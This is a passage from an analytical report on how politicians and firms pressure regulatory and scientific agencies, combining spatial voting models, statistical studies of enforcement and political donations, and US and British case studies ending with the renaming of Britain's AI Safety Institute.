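How much disagreement among overseers protects an agency depends on which policies they and the agency prefer. The political scientists John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan, and later Hammond and Knott in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996), studied this with models that place each participant's preferred policy on a line. Holburn and Vanden Bergh did the same for lobbying. Each participant likes a policy less the further it lies from their own position.

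Suppose the strictness of a testing programme can be set from 0 to 10. The House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and the agency runs the programme at 6. All three overseers must agree to a new statute (the example ignores Congress's power to override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber). The House and Senate would both like to lower strictness to 5, but the president would veto that law. They would refuse to raise it to the president's preferred 7. No new statute can therefore override the agency's choice of 6, and the same is true of any level from 3 to 7.

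Now suppose a manufacturer who wants weaker tests tries to sway the overseers. The last two columns give the result when only a statute can change the programme, and when the president alone can replace the agency's director with someone who shares the president's view.

| Manufacturer's success | House | Senate | President | Safe range | Strictness if only a statute can change it | Strictness if the president can replace the director |
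|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 to 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Moves the House to 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 to 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Moves the president to 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Moves the president to 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moves the president to 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 4 |

Moving the House to 1 changes nothing, because the House already wanted weaker tests and could not get them past the president. Moving the president from 7 to 6 also achieves nothing if only a statute can change the programme. Once the president reaches 5, all three overseers would support a law to weaken the tests, so the agency moves to 5 before they pass one. Moving the president to 4 gains the manufacturer nothing more, because the Senate now protects the agency at 5.

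The president's power to replace the director removes this resistance. Each point the manufacturer moves the president lowers the strictness of the tests by a point. Congress can't restore the old strictness by law, because the president would veto it. The power doesn't always favour industry, since a president who wants a strictness of 7 would use it to make the tests stricter, but it means a firm has to persuade only one person.

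Disagreement within one chamber can also protect an agency. Wikisum's *Shipan*, notes on a 2004 article, describes a model in which a committee decides whether to send a bill to the full chamber, which can amend it freely. Suppose that, on a numbered scale, the committee wants policy at 5 and the chamber wants it at 3. If an agency sets policy at 6, the committee would prefer 5, but the chamber would amend any bill to 3, which the committee likes even less than 6. So the committee does nothing, and the agency could move policy up to 7 before the committee had reason to act.

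Shipan tested the model on several decades of investigations by the Food and Drug Administration. In years when the model predicted that the full chamber would get its way, the chamber's ideology had a strong effect on the number of investigations. In years when the committee had reason to block any bill, the president's ideology had a weak effect, smaller than Shipan expected. However, the model fits the data no better than a simpler regression, and Shipan gives no reason for treating more investigations as a sign of a more liberal agency.

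### Who must agree, and what happens if nobody does

Levers differ in how many people must agree before an overseer can use them. They also differ in what happens when the overseers don't agree, which is often just as important.

| Lever | Who must agree | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate set by statute | House, Senate and president, to change it | The mandate stays |
| Mandate set by a department | The department's head or the president, to change it | The mandate stays |
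| Annual appropriation | House, Senate and president, to renew it | The money lapses |
| Director removable at will | One superior, to dismiss the director | The director stays |
| Report that needs clearance | One superior, to release it | The report stays unpublished |

A new statute and an annual appropriation need the same three approvals. Until the overseers agree, the agency's existing mandate stays in force, but its annual funding can lapse. One overseer can therefore protect the mandate by refusing to agree to a new law, but needs the other two to approve the budget every year.

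Suppose the Senate and the president want to give an agency the $50 million it needs, but the House wants to give it only $20 million. If the House won't go higher, the others must choose between $20 million and nothing, and they will probably take the $20 million. The president can't get more money by vetoing the bill. But the House's refusal may also hold up funding for agencies it likes. Congress can also pass a temporary law that continues last year's funding, and the agency's supporters may then be content to wait. The House's threat is probably most believable when the cut is a small item in a large bill, because the agency's supporters won't risk the whole bill to prevent the cut.

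An official who must clear a report before publication can suppress it by leaving it unread, and may never have to give an order that someone could leak. If the agency can publish on its own authority, the official has to step in to block the report.

Having more overseers also makes an agency less safe when any of them can punish it alone. In the earlier example, each of three overseers has an even chance of wanting to punish the agency. The chance of punishment is one in eight if all three must agree, but seven in eight if any one of them is enough. That raises q × L from 5 to 35, so the agency that valued publishing at 6 stays silent.

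A single congressional committee can impose some punishments on its own. Gailmard points out that it can embarrass an agency's managers, which administrators try hard to avoid, partly because it makes their own staff harder to manage. A hostile hearing harms an agency less than losing its budget does, but several committees can each hold one. *The Congressional Competition for Control of Delegated Power* describes committee members as rivals for control of agencies who sometimes defy the majority of Congress, and warns that small groups of legislators could end up driving agencies' decisions. A firm can also put pressure on an agency without any overseer's help by suing it. Spiller and Liao note that a lawsuit can serve partly to warn an agency that a policy will be extremely expensive to pursue.

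Deadlock may even increase the use of controls that don't require overseers to agree. Rezaee (2016), in *Essays on Presidential and Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch*, observes that gridlock in Congress is leading presidents and parts of Congress to pursue their policies inside the executive branch. An agency that gridlock protects from new laws may therefore face more instructions, reviews and changes of leadership.

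### Which agencies this protects

Disagreement among overseers protects an agency best when a statute sets out its duties, its money does not depend on a yearly vote, it can publish without permission and no single person can dismiss its head. The overseers must also continue to disagree, so an election that gives one party the House, the Senate and the presidency can suddenly shrink the agency's safe range, even if no law about the agency has changed.

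An ordinary agency inside an American department has only part of this protection. Congress would struggle to abolish its statutory duties over a president's objection, so the agency may resist a hostile subcommittee for years. But the president's appointees in the department can replace its director or hold its reports, so it may quickly give way to them. Its freedom to publish against a firm's wishes therefore depends largely on whether the firm can persuade those appointees.

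A unit that a department created without a statute has the least protection. Its overseers can change its work without passing a law, so the safe range between them doesn't protect it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the NIST centre a new role in June 2025 without a vote in Congress, which is one reason for later proposals to write the centre into law. Deadlock also hurts such a unit, because if a secretary stops its tests, Congress needs a new statute to restart them, and a president who wanted the tests stopped can veto it.

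## Statistical evidence on political pressure and agency decisions

Researchers can't randomly assign political threats to agencies, so they compare agencies before and after their overseers change, and firms that have political connections with firms that don't. Most of this work concerns agencies that enforce rules or set prices, because those decisions leave records that are easy to count. Applying the results to an agency that only publishes findings takes some guesswork.

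### New leaders and budget signals

Wood and Waterman's *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991) followed the output of seven US agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations and looked for shifts after politicians used one of their means of control. All seven agencies responded. New appointments had a larger effect than budgets, legislation, reorganisations or signals from Congress.

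The Federal Trade Commission was therefore not a special case. But a new agency head can change an agency's output just by giving different orders, even if the staff who carry them out aren't afraid. The study also covers only one change of government, at a time when faith in regulation was falling generally, and it doesn't identify which interest groups gained.

*Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2011) argues that presidents often use agency posts for patronage, and that this can make the agency harder for them to control.

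Budgets may matter more than Wood and Waterman's ranking suggests. A cut could leave an agency without enough money to do its job, or it could signal that the agency's overseers are displeased. Daniel Carpenter, who later helped to write the strict definition of capture, found in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation* (1996) that presidents and congressional committees influenced agencies through the signal. For example, an agency that loses $2 million out of $100 million can still afford nearly all its inspections, but it may go easier on the industry whose allies proposed the cut.

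Carpenter also found that a longer chain of command slows an agency's response to its budget. That might explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a comparison covering a few years around 1980 could miss slow reactions.

This is about as close as the budget research comes to capture by threat. A small cut probably works as a warning only if the agency expects something worse to follow. But a small cut could also influence an agency that isn't frightened and simply wants to know what its overseers would like.

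### Transfers in the Indian civil service

Evidence from India shows more clearly what politicians do to individual officials. The Indian Administrative Service is the country's elite civil service, with fewer than 5,000 officers in 2005. State politicians cannot dismiss its officers, demote them or cut their pay, but they can move them to other posts. Officers regard a move from the finance department to youth affairs as effectively a demotion.

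In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani (2012) studied the careers of 2,802 officers in 19 states between 1980 and 2004. In an average year, an officer had a 53% chance of being transferred. A new chief minister, who heads the state government, raised that chance by about 5 percentage points, and most of the extra transfers came within four months. The increase was 7.6 points when a new party also took power and 3.7 points when the party stayed the same, but the difference is not statistically significant. Chief ministers who took over between elections had nearly the same effect as those who won one, so the extra transfers were not just a reshuffle that administrators had timed for an expected handover.

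Ability gave officers some protection from transfers. Those who ranked in the top 20 of their entry year were 2.2 percentage points less likely than others to move when a new chief minister arrived. Nearly all of that difference came from moves between important and unimportant posts. Iyer and Mani argue that every politician wants the most skilled officers in important posts and gives the remaining important posts to loyal officers. In Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand, officers who shared a caste with the chief minister's party base were more likely to get important posts.

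The study's main weakness is that it measures what politicians do to officials, not how officials respond. If an officer faces the same risk of transfer whatever she decides, that risk gives her no reason to please anyone. The extra 5 points show that politicians use transfers, but not how many of those transfers officers could have avoided by complying. Iyer and Mani also looked at road construction and immunisation, and the figures were consistent with their model's implication that districts with many transfers need not do worse than districts with few.

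The motive for a transfer can't be inferred from the transfer alone. After the April 2026 election in Tamil Nadu, the new government moved nearly 200 senior civil servants and police officers in a little over a month, according to South First's *Political vengeance or routine?* The new chief minister, C. Joseph Vijay, had complained about certain officers before the vote, but the experts in that account considered most of the transfers a routine realignment after an election.

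### Firms with friends in politics

Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, extended this research to firms by comparing their political giving and lobbying with their treatment by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms with long-standing political connections were less likely to face enforcement actions, and paid lower penalties when they did.

Donors differ from other firms in many ways, which is a serious problem for any comparison of how an agency treats the two groups. An agency might act against 10 of 1,000 firms that give to politicians and 20 of 1,000 that don't. If 100 firms in each group broke the rules, the agency was half as likely to punish an offender who was a donor. If only 50 donors and 100 other firms broke the rules, it punished one offender in five in both groups. Researchers know how many firms the agency acted against, but usually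 not how many broke the rules.

Correia found that contributions to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC reduced enforcement more than other contributions did. This partly answers the objection that donors may simply have had better accountants, because better accountants wouldn't obviously explain why it mattered which politicians the donors supported.

Another part of the SEC, the Division of Corporation Finance, seems to behave in the opposite way. It reviews companies' filings and sends a "comment letter" when it has concerns. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, examined these letters from 2005 to 2012. Firms that made political contributions had a 38.5% chance of receiving one, compared with 33.7% for otherwise similar firms that made none. Top contributors to the legislators who oversee the SEC were also more likely to get letters. The reviews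 of connected firms covered more issues and involved more senior staff.

Heese and colleagues think connected firms most likely get extra scrutiny because reviewers treat political connections as a warning sign. On this view, connected firms then fix their accounts early and fewer of them face enforcement, which would explain Correia's result without capture. Heese and colleagues also consider whether politicians influence only enforcement, where politically appointed commissioners vote in closed meetings on staff recommendations. The commissioners have no direct say over comment letters. They object that this would explain why the letters show no favouritism, but not why connected firms get extra scrutiny. That's right, but both explanations could be true, because staff could look harder at connected firms while commissioners punish them less.

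A study of air pollution supports the second half of that combination. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) compares firms that donated to narrow election winners with firms that donated to narrow losers. Because a narrow winner could easily have lost, the two groups should be alike except that one has a politician it backed in office. The connected firms emitted as much regulated pollution as the others, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them as often, but they faced less enforcement and lower penalties. The difference was larger where the politician could influence the regulators and where the firm mattered more to the politician.

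Early repairs can't easily explain this, because the emissions were the same, which makes this the best of the enforcement studies. Its main limitation is that firms that donated to candidates in close races may not be typical. Chamon and Kaplan found that groups seeking favours gave more to candidates who won easily, and a design based on close elections provides little evidence about those donations.

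Both agencies seem to have investigated connected firms at least as thoroughly as others, then gone easier on them when deciding the consequences. That is mildly reassuring for technical agencies, whose work is more like the investigation, although Gordon and Hafer's nuclear data point the other way, since big spenders there got fewer inspections. An agency that only publishes findings, such as a testing laboratory, also has no later stage at which it can be lenient. If firms apply pressure at whatever point hurts them most, they will press a laboratory over its report.

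### Contributions and electricity profits

Electricity companies are convenient to study because state commissions decide how much profit they may make. Fremeth and colleagues studied all 183 US firms from 1999 to 2010, comparing each firm with itself over time. They counted the "intervenors" in each firm's last price review, such as consumer advocates and industrial customers, most of whom argue against higher prices. When a firm faced about six more intervenors than average, it gave state politicians 27% more, or roughly $8,500 a year.

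If firms give politicians money so that they will lean on regulators, the money should be worth more when regulators depend on politicians for another term. For each extra intervenor, firms gave $115 more a month when commissioners were an average distance from reappointment, and $135 more when reappointment was about ten months nearer. The difference is only $20, and the estimate behind it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though Fremeth and colleagues call it strong support. The commissioners' experience made a clearer difference. Firms gave $160 more per extra intervenor when commissioners averaged about two years in office, and $62 more when they averaged about seven. A firm's response to each intervenor roughly doubled in the year before it announced a merger, which commissions have to approve.

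These figures show what firms believe about regulators. They don't show that the commissions gave way, and a firm could be wasting its money.

In *Power Play*, Van Orden (2023) measured the commissions' decisions instead. A 1935 federal law had barred many electricity companies from giving company money to political campaigns. Congress repealed it in 2005, which made such gifts legal in 30 states, while state law still prohibited them in the other 20. Van Orden compared how outcomes changed in the two groups of states.

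In states where the gifts became legal, companies raised their political giving by about $46,000 a year relative to companies in the other states, more than doubling it. Commissions there allowed returns on shareholders' money that were 0.4 percentage points higher, worth around $4 million a year to each utility. The increase was smaller in states that capped contributions and larger in those where the legislature helped choose commissioners. It was also larger under Democratic governors, whom Van Orden assumes to be less friendly to the industry. This fits Holburn and Vanden Bergh's argument that a firm sometimes gains most by trying to influence an overseer who dislikes its position.

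The design is good because no company chose which state law it was under. But the repeal also set off a wave of mergers, which could have affected profits. Van Orden tried to account for this by comparing utilities that had the same parent company but operated in different states. One working paper on one industry is still limited evidence, and Van Orden cites Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021), who found that looser campaign finance rules did not bring insurance firms better treatment from regulators.

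No formula gives the correct return for a utility, so commissioners have to use their judgement, and a favour can look like an honest estimate. Something similar can happen in technical work when someone judges whether a product is "safe enough", though a measured failure rate leaves less room for it.

### Lobbying at the White House

In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), the political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the White House budget office. Regulations were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied the office. This was also true when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

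Groups choose which regulations to lobby on, and they may choose those that the office was going to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee used a statistical model to correct for this, but the correction works only as far as the model is right. A change during review may also be an improvement. The study is still useful for showing who benefits, because it compares different kinds of lobbyist before the same reviewers. It measures override rather than capture by threat, since the office can insist on a change whether or not the agency is afraid.

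### Other reasons for leniency

A regulator might favour firms even when no politician is involved. In Leaver's model, a company threatens to publicise a regulator's mistake if the regulator is tough, but keeps quiet if the regulator is generous. Able regulators don't mind, since they expect to be right. Less able ones are sometimes generous to keep their errors out of the news.

Leaver tested this on the state commissions. When an electricity company's costs fall, a conscientious commission should open a review and lower its prices, while a timid one will leave them unchanged. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with longer terms worry less about their reputation with a future employer, so they should open more reviews when costs are falling. If companies were bribing commissioners, longer terms should have the opposite effect, because commissioners who will be in office for years are cheaper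 to bribe. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. An extra year was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or around $7 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

Leaver concludes that the figures "soundly reject the capture hypothesis", but that hypothesis is about bribery. Commissioners with longer terms also depend on politicians for reappointment less often, so a commission that feared the governor would produce much the same pattern as one that feared the newspapers.

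Legislators may also pressure agencies to win votes. A legislator who asks an agency to go easy on a large local employer may be thinking of jobs, and would do the same if the employer had never donated. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) argues that research on the SEC had ignored this possibility, although Stigler had raised it decades earlier. Evidence from close elections doesn't entirely rule it out, because the firms that matter most to a politician may matter for their workers' votes as well as their money.

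Anticipatory compliance makes political pressure look weaker than it is. If every firm in an industry has powerful allies, the agency may treat them all leniently, and comparing firms would then show no effect. Studies of enforcement actions also miss the cases that officials decided not to open. Adding more years of data doesn't help if the agency was equally cautious in all of them.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

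Agencies change their conduct when their overseers change. Weingast and Moran found this, as did Wood and Waterman, and it is hard to think of another explanation that would cover all the agencies they studied. There is fairly good evidence that firms with political connections get lighter penalties and higher permitted profits, with some real exceptions. The evidence that officials give way out of fear is much weaker, because nearly all of these results would look the same if overseers had picked sympathetic officials, given direct orders or offered rewards. None of the studies measures whether an agency altered a scientific finding.

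A better test needs a change in a firm's influence that neither the firm nor the agency chose. Researchers have found several such changes. Cohen and Li, in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, use the timing and location of congressional elections. Wang, in *Political Connections, Environmental Violations and Punishment*, uses an October 2013 Chinese rule that forced many politically connected company directors to resign.

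Such a study would also need an independent measure of the truth. For a laboratory that tests products, a second laboratory with different overseers could test a random sample of the same products, including those the first had decided not to test. Suppose a committee funds the first laboratory, and some makers' favoured candidates narrowly won seats on it while others' narrowly lost. If the second laboratory finds that 10% of products fail in both groups, but the first reports 10% for makers whose candidates lost and 6% for makers whose candidates won, something has shielded the makers with winning candidates. Researchers could then repeat the comparison at a laboratory whose budget the committee doesn't control. A gap only at the laboratory the committee funds would be good evidence for capture by threat, although the hope of a bigger budget could have the same effect.

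The laboratory's drafts would show when the change happened. If the drafts give 10% and the published reports give 6%, someone lowered the figure after the tests. If the drafts already give 6%, the staff treated certain products leniently or avoided testing them.

Researchers can get some of the necessary records. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* matches nearly two decades of corporate political spending with records of SEC investigations obtained partly through a freedom-of-information request. Drafts are harder to get because US law lets agencies withhold many of their internal deliberations.

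## Technical agencies overridden in the United States and Britain

A public dispute over an agency usually leaves a record of hearings, letters and news reports. These records often show who complained, which overseer acted and what the agency did next, details that statistics rarely show. Four of the six cases here are American and two are British. A businessman campaigned for the 1953 override, but no firm seems to have wanted the one in August 2025.

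### A battery additive and the National Bureau of Standards

The National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory and the forerunner of NIST, began testing battery additives in the early 1920s. Most were cheap salts whose sellers promised that they would revive worn-out car batteries, and in 1925 the bureau condemned them. In the late 1940s a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, started selling one called AD-X2, which contained the usual salts. According to Martin (2025) in *Political currents*, the bureau tested it repeatedly, once together with Ritchie, and found no effect. Its scientists thought customers were satisfied because they had followed the instructions to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any additive.

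Ritchie gathered testimonials, hired a retired Berkeley chemistry professor as a consultant and asked politicians for help. Senator William Knowland wrote to the bureau for him in December 1948, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, a history on NIST's website. Twenty-nine members of Congress had contacted the bureau about AD-X2 by early 1952, according to the American Physical Society's *May 1, 1953* (2024). The bureau ran more tests and got the same result. In February 1953 the Post Office relied on those tests to ban Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

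Five years of letters had taken up the bureau's time but had not changed its finding. Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, could do more because the bureau's director worked for him. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the postmaster general to suspend the ban, and in late March his department asked the director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place". His side also told reporters that Astin would have had to leave anyway, but Physics Today noted at the time that Weeks's public statement was almost entirely about the additive.

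Astin resigned at once. Nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to resign too, physicists organised a campaign, and a column attacking the dismissal appeared in about 300 newspapers. On 17 April Weeks let Astin stay on while the National Academy of Sciences examined the bureau's work.

At the Senate hearings in June, Republican senators asked why so many businessmen kept buying AD-X2 if it did nothing. They trusted mechanics who had used it on real vehicles over laboratory tests. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical because it controlled for everything else that might affect a battery. The senators were unconvinced, and their report treated the question as open. The academy's committee, however, called the tests "excellent" and agreed that the additive was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953).

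In August Weeks announced that Astin would remain, and he ran the bureau until 1969. At about the same time, the Post Office cancelled its order against Ritchie, citing the senators' view that the matter remained unsettled. The bureau kept its finding, but the cancellation removed the finding's main practical consequence. Ritchie could sell by mail again, which was probably what he cared about most.

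The affair supports the view that agencies can resist, and people usually describe it as a victory for independent science. The dismissal failed mainly because the staff threatened to leave, and their departure would have wrecked several military programmes. Rival overseers did little to resist it, since the secretary and the leading senators were on the same side. Astin's personality also helped. His predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who had left in 1951 under attack from a congressional committee, and Martin thinks the affair might have gone differently with another director. Some members of the bureau's visiting committee had considered using the quarrel to replace Astin with someone they liked better.

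The case also shows that a firm may need to spend little to get a technical agency overridden. Ritchie ran a small company without industry backing, and he needed only one overseer who already believed in small business and in the product.

### A back-pain guideline and a health research agency

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of its founders, recalled that leading members of both parties had supported it (Rockefeller (1995), in *The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research*). Between 1992 and 1996 the agency issued 19 guidelines for doctors, using a different panel of outside experts for each.

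The panel on acute low back pain reported in December 1994. It found that spinal manipulation could help some patients during the first month, and it discouraged surgery, according to Dynamic Chiropractic's *Federal Low Back Pain Guidelines Released*. Richard Deyo, a doctor who had worked on the research, later said that the conclusion that had caused the trouble was that spinal fusion "has little place" in treating acute back pain. Many back surgeons performed fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae.

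Their associations objected. A spokesman for the neurosurgeons said the panel had overstepped its bounds. In Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR low back guideline is obsolete, says Richard Deyo, MD*, Deyo described "a well-organized letter writing campaign to Congress" and blamed groups such as the North American Spine Society for adding to the furor. A group of Texas surgeons complained to the Texas members of Congress, according to the trade magazine Managed Care (1999). Doctors also had objections that weren't about income. Many saw the guidelines as orders in disguise, and some feared that patients' lawyers would use them in court.

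In 1995 some members of Congress wanted to close the agency. The new Republican majority was looking for programmes to cut, and the surgeons gave it a reason to start with this one. Rockefeller and Senator Tom Daschle defended the agency on the Senate floor. In *The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research*, Daschle added that industry representatives had praised it too. The agency survived, but its annual funding fell from roughly $160 million to roughly $125 million. Two trade magazines wrote that Congress had cut the budget in half, which probably overstates the loss.

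In April 1996 the agency announced that it would stop writing guidelines. It then paid outside centres to review the evidence and left the recommendations to others. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR undergoes reconstructive surgery* notes that a planned guideline on headaches never appeared. In 1999 Congress renewed the agency under a new name without the word "policy".

Of the six cases, this is the best evidence for capture by threat. An organised group wanted the agency punished, and overseers came close to abolishing it. The agency then stopped producing guidelines altogether, even on conditions that back surgeons never treat. Guidelines were only part of its work, so giving them up was probably a small sacrifice to protect the rest. The withdrawal also lasted, as the strict definition of capture requires.

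The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes a history from the journal Health Affairs, which says that an association of back surgeons tried to get the agency defunded. That shows intent, but not how much of the cut the surgeons caused, because the same Congress was trying to shrink many other programmes. The other two views also explain part of the story. Disagreement among overseers seems to have saved the agency from abolition. And a legislature is entitled to decide that the government should not tell doctors how to treat patients, although that argument would be more convincing if the decision had not followed so closely on one unwelcome guideline.

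### Gun research at the Centers for Disease Control

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, funded research on gun injuries. One well-known study found that keeping a gun at home put the people living there at greater risk. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which represents gun owners, considered this work political, with some reason. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre, said in 1994 that smoking had once been glamorous and was now "dirty, deadly—and banned", and that the country should see guns the same way. Government Executive (2018) reports that gun-rights advocates seized on such statements.

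A 1996 spending bill included a provision by Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas that barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The NRA had lobbied for the provision. At the same time, Congress took away $2.6 million, exactly what the CDC had been spending on gun research. The provision did not forbid research, but as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* explains, people interpreted it as a ban, and federally funded work on gun injuries almost stopped. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the provision left CDC officials unsure what research was allowed.

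Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for gun control, calculated that the CDC's spending on gun research fell by 96% between 1996 and 2012 (Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA Explains Why Congress Just Gave Him Hope*). If spending started at $2.6 million, a figure from the same article, about $100,000 remained. In 2009, a study from another federal health institute looked at whether carrying a gun affects the risk of being shot. Congress afterwards extended the wording to every agency in the health department (Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*).

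Some people dispute that the Dickey amendment stopped any research. John Lott, who runs the Crime Prevention Research Center, called the idea a myth in testimony to a House subcommittee (Lott (2019), in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*). The firearms industry's trade body, NSSF (2019), said the law had only ever restricted advocacy. The text does restrict only advocacy, and the National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, kept paying for gun studies. The amendment's effect is also less clear in the publication record than in the funding record. According to *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, papers on gun violence began a decade-long decline around 2000 in medicine, the life sciences and the social sciences. Social scientists depended less on CDC money, and violent crime was falling, so the amendment may explain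 only part of the decline.

The CDC's own withdrawal is harder to explain without fear. If the agency had believed the text of the law, it could have shifted a little money to gun research from another injury programme. It mostly didn't, even after President Obama directed it in January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook school shooting, to study the causes of gun violence. Congress provided no new money for the work. In 2018 Congress attached a statement to a spending bill saying that the CDC could do such research. In PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line*, researchers said the statement would not matter without funding.

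At the end of 2019, Congress gave the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $25 million to share for gun violence research, half of what Democrats had asked for, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020). Research recovered quickly. Figures in Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, imply that five federal agencies spent about $54 million a year on it between 2020 and 2022, including $33.5 million from the NIH and $16.3 million from the CDC.

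Congress again gave the CDC and the NIH $12.5 million each for the 2026 budget year (AAMC), but the administration had already dismissed much of the CDC's workforce. Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) cites a source inside the injury centre who said that about 250 of its roughly 700 staff remained. By October 2026 a union counted around 50 CDC programmes that Congress had funded but that had few staff, including some in injury prevention, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026).

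The 2025 layoffs at the CDC look like a general attack on the agency that happened to please the NRA. In an article about the layoffs, NRA (2025) called the injury centre the "epicenter" of the CDC's efforts against guns. But the same cuts emptied programmes on epilepsy, smoking and Alzheimer's disease, which no gun group wanted gone.

From 1996 to 2019 the CDC gave up much more than the law required, which makes this the clearest example here of anticipatory compliance. The Dickey amendment itself was a fairly legitimate override, since Congress passed it openly, gave a reason and left published studies alone. Congress acted less legitimately when it took away the exact sum that had paid for the research, because this showed the agency which work had caused offence. The case is also evidence against relying on divided overseers. Congress and the president disagreed about gun research for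 years, and their disagreement left the research without money.

### A new chair for Britain's competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates mergers and markets in the United Kingdom. It can issue binding orders, so it is not purely a technical agency, but its orders rest on its staff's findings about how markets work. By 2024 ministers thought those findings were leading to too much intervention. One complaint was that the CMA had delayed a merger between the mobile networks Vodafone and Three, which it eventually approved.

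To reassure the government, the CMA set up a council to advise it on growth and investment, and on 13 January 2025 it wrote that it was "fully supportive" of the government's focus on growth, according to the law firm Willkie. Eight days later its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, left. The government called this a resignation, but the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* said that ministers had forced him out. Chancellor Rachel Reeves explained that he had a "different strategic approach" (Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025)). His temporary replacement was Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. The Department for Business and Trade's announcement, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), referred to regulators "supercharging the economy with pro-business decisions". As he left, Bokkerink warned that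 competition authorities could become vulnerable to "short-term expediency or vested interests", Retail Week reported.

In the models of capture by threat, an agency complies because compliance protects it. But the CMA lost its chair even though it had moved towards the government's position. Ministers may have thought it had not moved far enough, or wanted a visible dismissal. Reeves and the business secretary were about to court investors in Davos, and government sources told the BBC that they wanted to send a signal about growth.

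Gurr became permanent chair in February 2026 for a five-year term. The law firm Macfarlanes finds in *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope it is currently walking* that concerns about weaker enforcement have some basis. The CMA was opening fewer merger cases than in any year since the present system began. It had planned a staff of 200 for its work on digital markets, but that staff had shrunk by 16% to 62. Some criticism went too far, though. Members of Parliament complained that the CMA had vetoed no mergers in a year, but it had blocked one in January 2026.

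Cloud computing is the obvious place to look for favours to Amazon. A CMA inquiry had recommended that the authority consider placing Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest providers, under its binding digital rules. On 31 March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies, according to *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026). It decided at the same time to investigate Microsoft's business software. Gurr took no part in the decision, and another director chaired the discussion, according to a footnote in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition regime*.

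By October Amazon and Microsoft had dropped their fees for moving data to a rival, though the CMA said they had more to do. The CMA also proposed to bring Microsoft under its strictest digital rules, partly because of how Microsoft licenses software to competing cloud providers. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*, covers both steps. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Amazon stands to gain as one of those competing providers, but so does Google, and Microsoft escaped binding rules on its cloud business just as Amazon did, so this is weak evidence of a pattern favouring Amazon.

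The authority has become more active elsewhere. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) lists six new consumer investigations since April, including ones into Ryanair and Microsoft, and fines of more than £11.8 million. The authority probably would not have opened these investigations if it had simply given in to business.

Democratic control explains this case best. Elected ministers changed an authority's priorities, said so in public and answered questions about it. No published evidence shows that Amazon or any other firm asked for Bokkerink's removal, so the case does not meet the strict test for capture, even though the choice of successor looked bad. The case also fits the prediction that British agencies have few rival overseers to turn to. A parliamentary committee questioned Gurr, raised concerns about the CMA's independence and made recommendations, but the government did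 not have to follow them.

### Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI systems. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute defines its work. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-assisted crime, and the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

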